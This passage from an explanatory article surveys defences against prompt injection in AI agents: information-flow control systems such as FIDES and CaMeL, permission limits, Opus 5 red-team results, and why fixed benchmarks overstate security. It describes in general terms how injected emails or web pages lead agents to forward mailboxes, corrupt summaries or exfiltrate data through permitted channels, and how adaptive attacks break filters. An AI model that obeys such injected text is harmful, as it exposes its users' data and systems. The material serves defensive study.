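Action checks can prevent harm even if nobody noticed the injection. The check may be a classifier, a fixed rule or a person. OWASP recommends human approval for high-risk actions, and the Atlas agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn that people tire of frequent approval requests and that attackers can trick them. Action checks also do not protect someone who only wanted an answer, because a false summary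 may involve no action to block.

### A design that keeps untrusted text from choosing actions

David C credits researchers at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major publications on preventing injection by design. Their system, CaMeL, leaves the model unchanged and adds a software layer that controls how data moves through the agent's decisions, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). Costa and colleagues at Microsoft took a similar approach with their system, FIDES.

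An ordinary agent reads an email and then decides what to do next, so the email can affect the decision. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and ordinary software keeps track of the labels. Anything derived from both kinds counts as untrusted:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

where ⊔ stands for combining two labels. Another label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

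{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dan} = {Ben, Cara}

Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow a bank transfer only if the decision to make it came from trusted data, and a message only if every recipient has permission to read the contents.

With these rules alone, an agent could do very little after reading its first email, because the whole conversation would become untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data under a name and shows the model only the name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the data. If the task requires reading the data, a separate model with no tools reads it. Willison had earlier proposed this division between two models.

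Suppose a user asks for a summary of their three latest emails to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The main model requests the emails, and FIDES stores them under a name. The main model then uses that name to have the isolated model summarise them, and FIDES stores the summary under another name. The main model then has Slack send the stored summary to the colleague. It chose the tool and the recipient after reading only the user's request, so nothing in the emails could change either. If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the isolated model may follow it, but it cannot send anything.

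The email can still corrupt the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email with instructions to leave the summary empty. FIDES can apply a stricter policy that also requires the contents of a message to be trusted, but this would stop the agent from sending any summary of outside emails.

Other tasks require information from the emails before the agent can choose an action. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever someone asks for a meeting, the main model's next step depends on whether an email contains such a request. FIDES can limit the isolated model's answer to yes or no. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, though an attacker could still use it to get a false meeting into the calendar. The isolated model then extracts the date and names, and the main model passes them to the calendar without reading them.

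### What the design costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences for agents that use tools on untrusted data. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker's goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with the checks on. Against the best earlier defence, which removes tools the task does not need, 20 succeeded.

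An ordinary agent with the same label checks also stopped every attack, so the hiding of data adds little to security. Its purpose is to let the agent finish more of its work. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
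| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completes 84% of tasks and FIDES completes 50%. According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but this comparison uses the basic agent with checks, which averages 42%.

Some of the lost tasks are tasks the policy is supposed to block. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also the behaviour an injection relies on. In 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, the right action depended on what the agent found in the data, compared with 5% in office work and 10% in travel. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the names of stored data or made unnecessary tool calls. A better model can reduce those failures. With OpenAI's o1, completion in travel rose from 41% to 68%. Both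 models are now old, and current ones might do better still.

The zero for successful attacks means that no injection caused a forbidden action, though injections could still have other effects. AgentDojo's own software counted three successes against FIDES with checks, all in Slack, but the researchers excluded them after inspecting the results by hand. Across the study, they excluded cases where the policy had blocked the action, where the policy permitted it, or where the injection changed some text but not what the agent did.

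The researchers also treated a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data does not know in advance which fields attackers will use, and the guarantee fails if someone marks a poisoned document as trusted. But if the labels are correct, rewording the attack does not help, because the policy check does not depend on the wording.

### Limiting the damage

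Restricting an agent's permissions can reduce harm even when the model obeys an injection. If 1% of injections work on an agent that can pay out up to $10,000, the expected loss is up to $100 per injection. Training that halves the success rate would reduce this to $50. Limiting the agent's total payments to $100 would reduce it to $1 without changing the model.

David C reports a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not read the user's files or send messages in the user's name, because the stranger has no right to do either. An injection could then let the attacker do little that they could not already do themselves. But the rule would also prevent the assistant from using private files to answer a stranger's email,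 which people want assistants to do.

Willison's related idea of the "lethal trifecta" describes an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, which is enough for an attacker to steal the data. Under Meta's "rule of two", an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session unless a person approves its actions. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor at the security company Pillar Security. Fogel called both ideas useful for reducing damage but said that some attacks work with only two of the properties. For example, an agent can delete its user's files without an outside connection.

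Restrictions may achieve little if they allow the actions an attacker needs. Fogel described attacks in which lists of approved commands helped the attacker, because the necessary commands were already on the list. *Operationalizing CaMeL* makes a similar point about sandboxes, which confine a program to certain resources. If the sandbox permits email, an injected agent can send private data in an ordinary-looking message. A check on where the data came from could block that message and still let others through.

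OpenAI recommends that Atlas users keep the agent logged out of websites when the task doesn't require an account. It also recommends making specific requests, because telling an agent to take whatever action an inbox needs makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence it.

### The Opus 5 browser tests

The results in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 did the most to revive talk of a solution. The company tested browser agents in 129 environments kept out of training. Each contained an attack by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, and Anthropic chose environments in which the agent would always see the attack. There were ten attempts in each environment, and software checked whether the attack had worked.

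Anthropic ran the models in Claude Cowork, one of its products, first without safeguards and then with "auto mode", which uses probes to screen incoming text and a classifier to block dangerous tool calls.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | On | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 |
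| Opus 5 | Off | 4.30% | 15 of 129 | 0% | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | On | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.8% | 60 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 1.01% | 7 of 129 | 0% | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | On | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 |

Without safeguards, Opus 5 is much harder to attack than Opus 4.8. With auto mode, Opus 5 had no broken scenarios, but auto mode explains this result at least as much as the model does, since it also reduced broken scenarios from 71 to none for Mythos 5 and from 81 to one for Opus 4.8. The rates without safeguards are useful for comparing models, but no customer has that set-up, because Cowork always runs the probes.

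Zero successes in 129 scenarios would be consistent with attackers breaking up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios within ten attempts. This assumes the scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks an agent will meet, which they may not be. VentureBeat reported the same 31.5% for Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's May system card, also over 129 environments, so Anthropic seems to have kept much of the test unchanged. The July card describes its attackers in general as refining their attacks against the model, but does not specify whether any did so against auto mode.

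Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently because one examines incoming data and the other outgoing actions. If each missed 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% would get past both. But a request that looks like normal business might get past both layers for the same reason, which could bring the combined rate close to 5%. The browser results also omit how often auto mode blocked harmless actions, so readers can't compare that loss with the tasks that FIDES failed to complete.

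### Why fixed test sets overstate security

A fixed test set measures how a defence performs on average against existing attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a filter stops 98 of the 100 attacks in a public collection. The reported attack success rate is 2%, but anyone who tries the whole collection will find the two that work and can keep using them. They can also write new attacks, or rework one of the 98 until it gets past the filter. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them.

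Developers can also train on a published collection, deliberately or by accident, and their models then do well on it even if they are no harder to attack in other ways. Anthropic warns in its card that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security". The company retired an earlier benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases.

The choice of attacks can even reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's indirect tests, GPT-5.6 Luna was the hardest of three related models to attack, with an attack success rate of 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. On the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's July card, Luna was the easiest, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, compared with 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol. The two tests count attempts differently, which may explain part of the reversal.

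### Positions on whether the flaw can be fixed

David C argued in December 2025 that a language model, unlike a database, has no built-in distinction between commands and data. Training, filters and markers all try to add one from outside. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. David C suggests that an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have chosen a bad use for a language model.

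Fogel also blames the single sequence of tokens, but calls the problem unsolved rather than permanent. The advice to contain injected agents applies until models and the software that runs them can enforce firm boundaries between sources. OWASP's entry on prompt injection says it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". An agent can encounter hostile text almost anywhere, and the company says the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. It aims to make attacks harder and more expensive by finding them before outsiders do.

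The Opus 5 results made others more hopeful. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted them with OpenAI's statement, but noted that the zero result holds only with auto mode on. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Cherny has an obvious interest in the product, but his claim is narrower than The Decoder's headline and the measurements support it.

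Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at it in specific cases. A reader objected that the paper Schneier linked as support concerned jailbreaks and did not prove the impossibility. The reader found it plausible that current models will always confuse some sources, but thought that other architectures might not.

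Costa and colleagues accept that the model may obey an injection, and try to guarantee, without relying on the model's judgement, that certain actions cannot follow. Their success for some tasks is compatible with David C's argument, which is about the model alone. David C also recommends this kind of safeguard.

### Facts and standards

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Schneier and the reader disagree about whether every possible model must have the flaw. Pant and colleagues' theorem does not settle this because it does not cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately. Another question is whether auto mode would withstand skilled attackers who spent months on it. A public contest against the finished product could provide evidence. Anthropic was still setting up a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks, when it published the July card. A third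 question is how much useful work an agent can do under strict rules, and repeating the FIDES tests with current models would help answer it.

David C and The Decoder disagree mostly about what "solved" means. David C's standard is the fix for SQL injection, which works for every possible input. Even a measured attack success rate of zero would not meet that standard. The Decoder uses the word in a headline about one kind of agent in one company's products, based on a test, so both can be right about the same agent. The Opus 5 results came seven months after David C and OpenAI wrote, but they do not refute either, because neither had claimed that attack success rates could not fall.

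Willison (2026) agreed in June that training has made attacks much harder, but still advised against any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not rule out success by someone with a better method. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05%, but that limit applies only to attacks like those already tried. By this standard, an agent might be safe enough to summarise web pages but not to make bank transfers.

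Whether an attack counts against a claim to have solved prompt injection also depends on how the term is defined. In August 2026 Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode in Anthropic's coding product. Willison (2026) later accepted a reader's point that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The attack would therefore not count against such a claim, though the user's computer would be just as compromised. Rehberger advised running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach, which limits the damage from either kind of attack.
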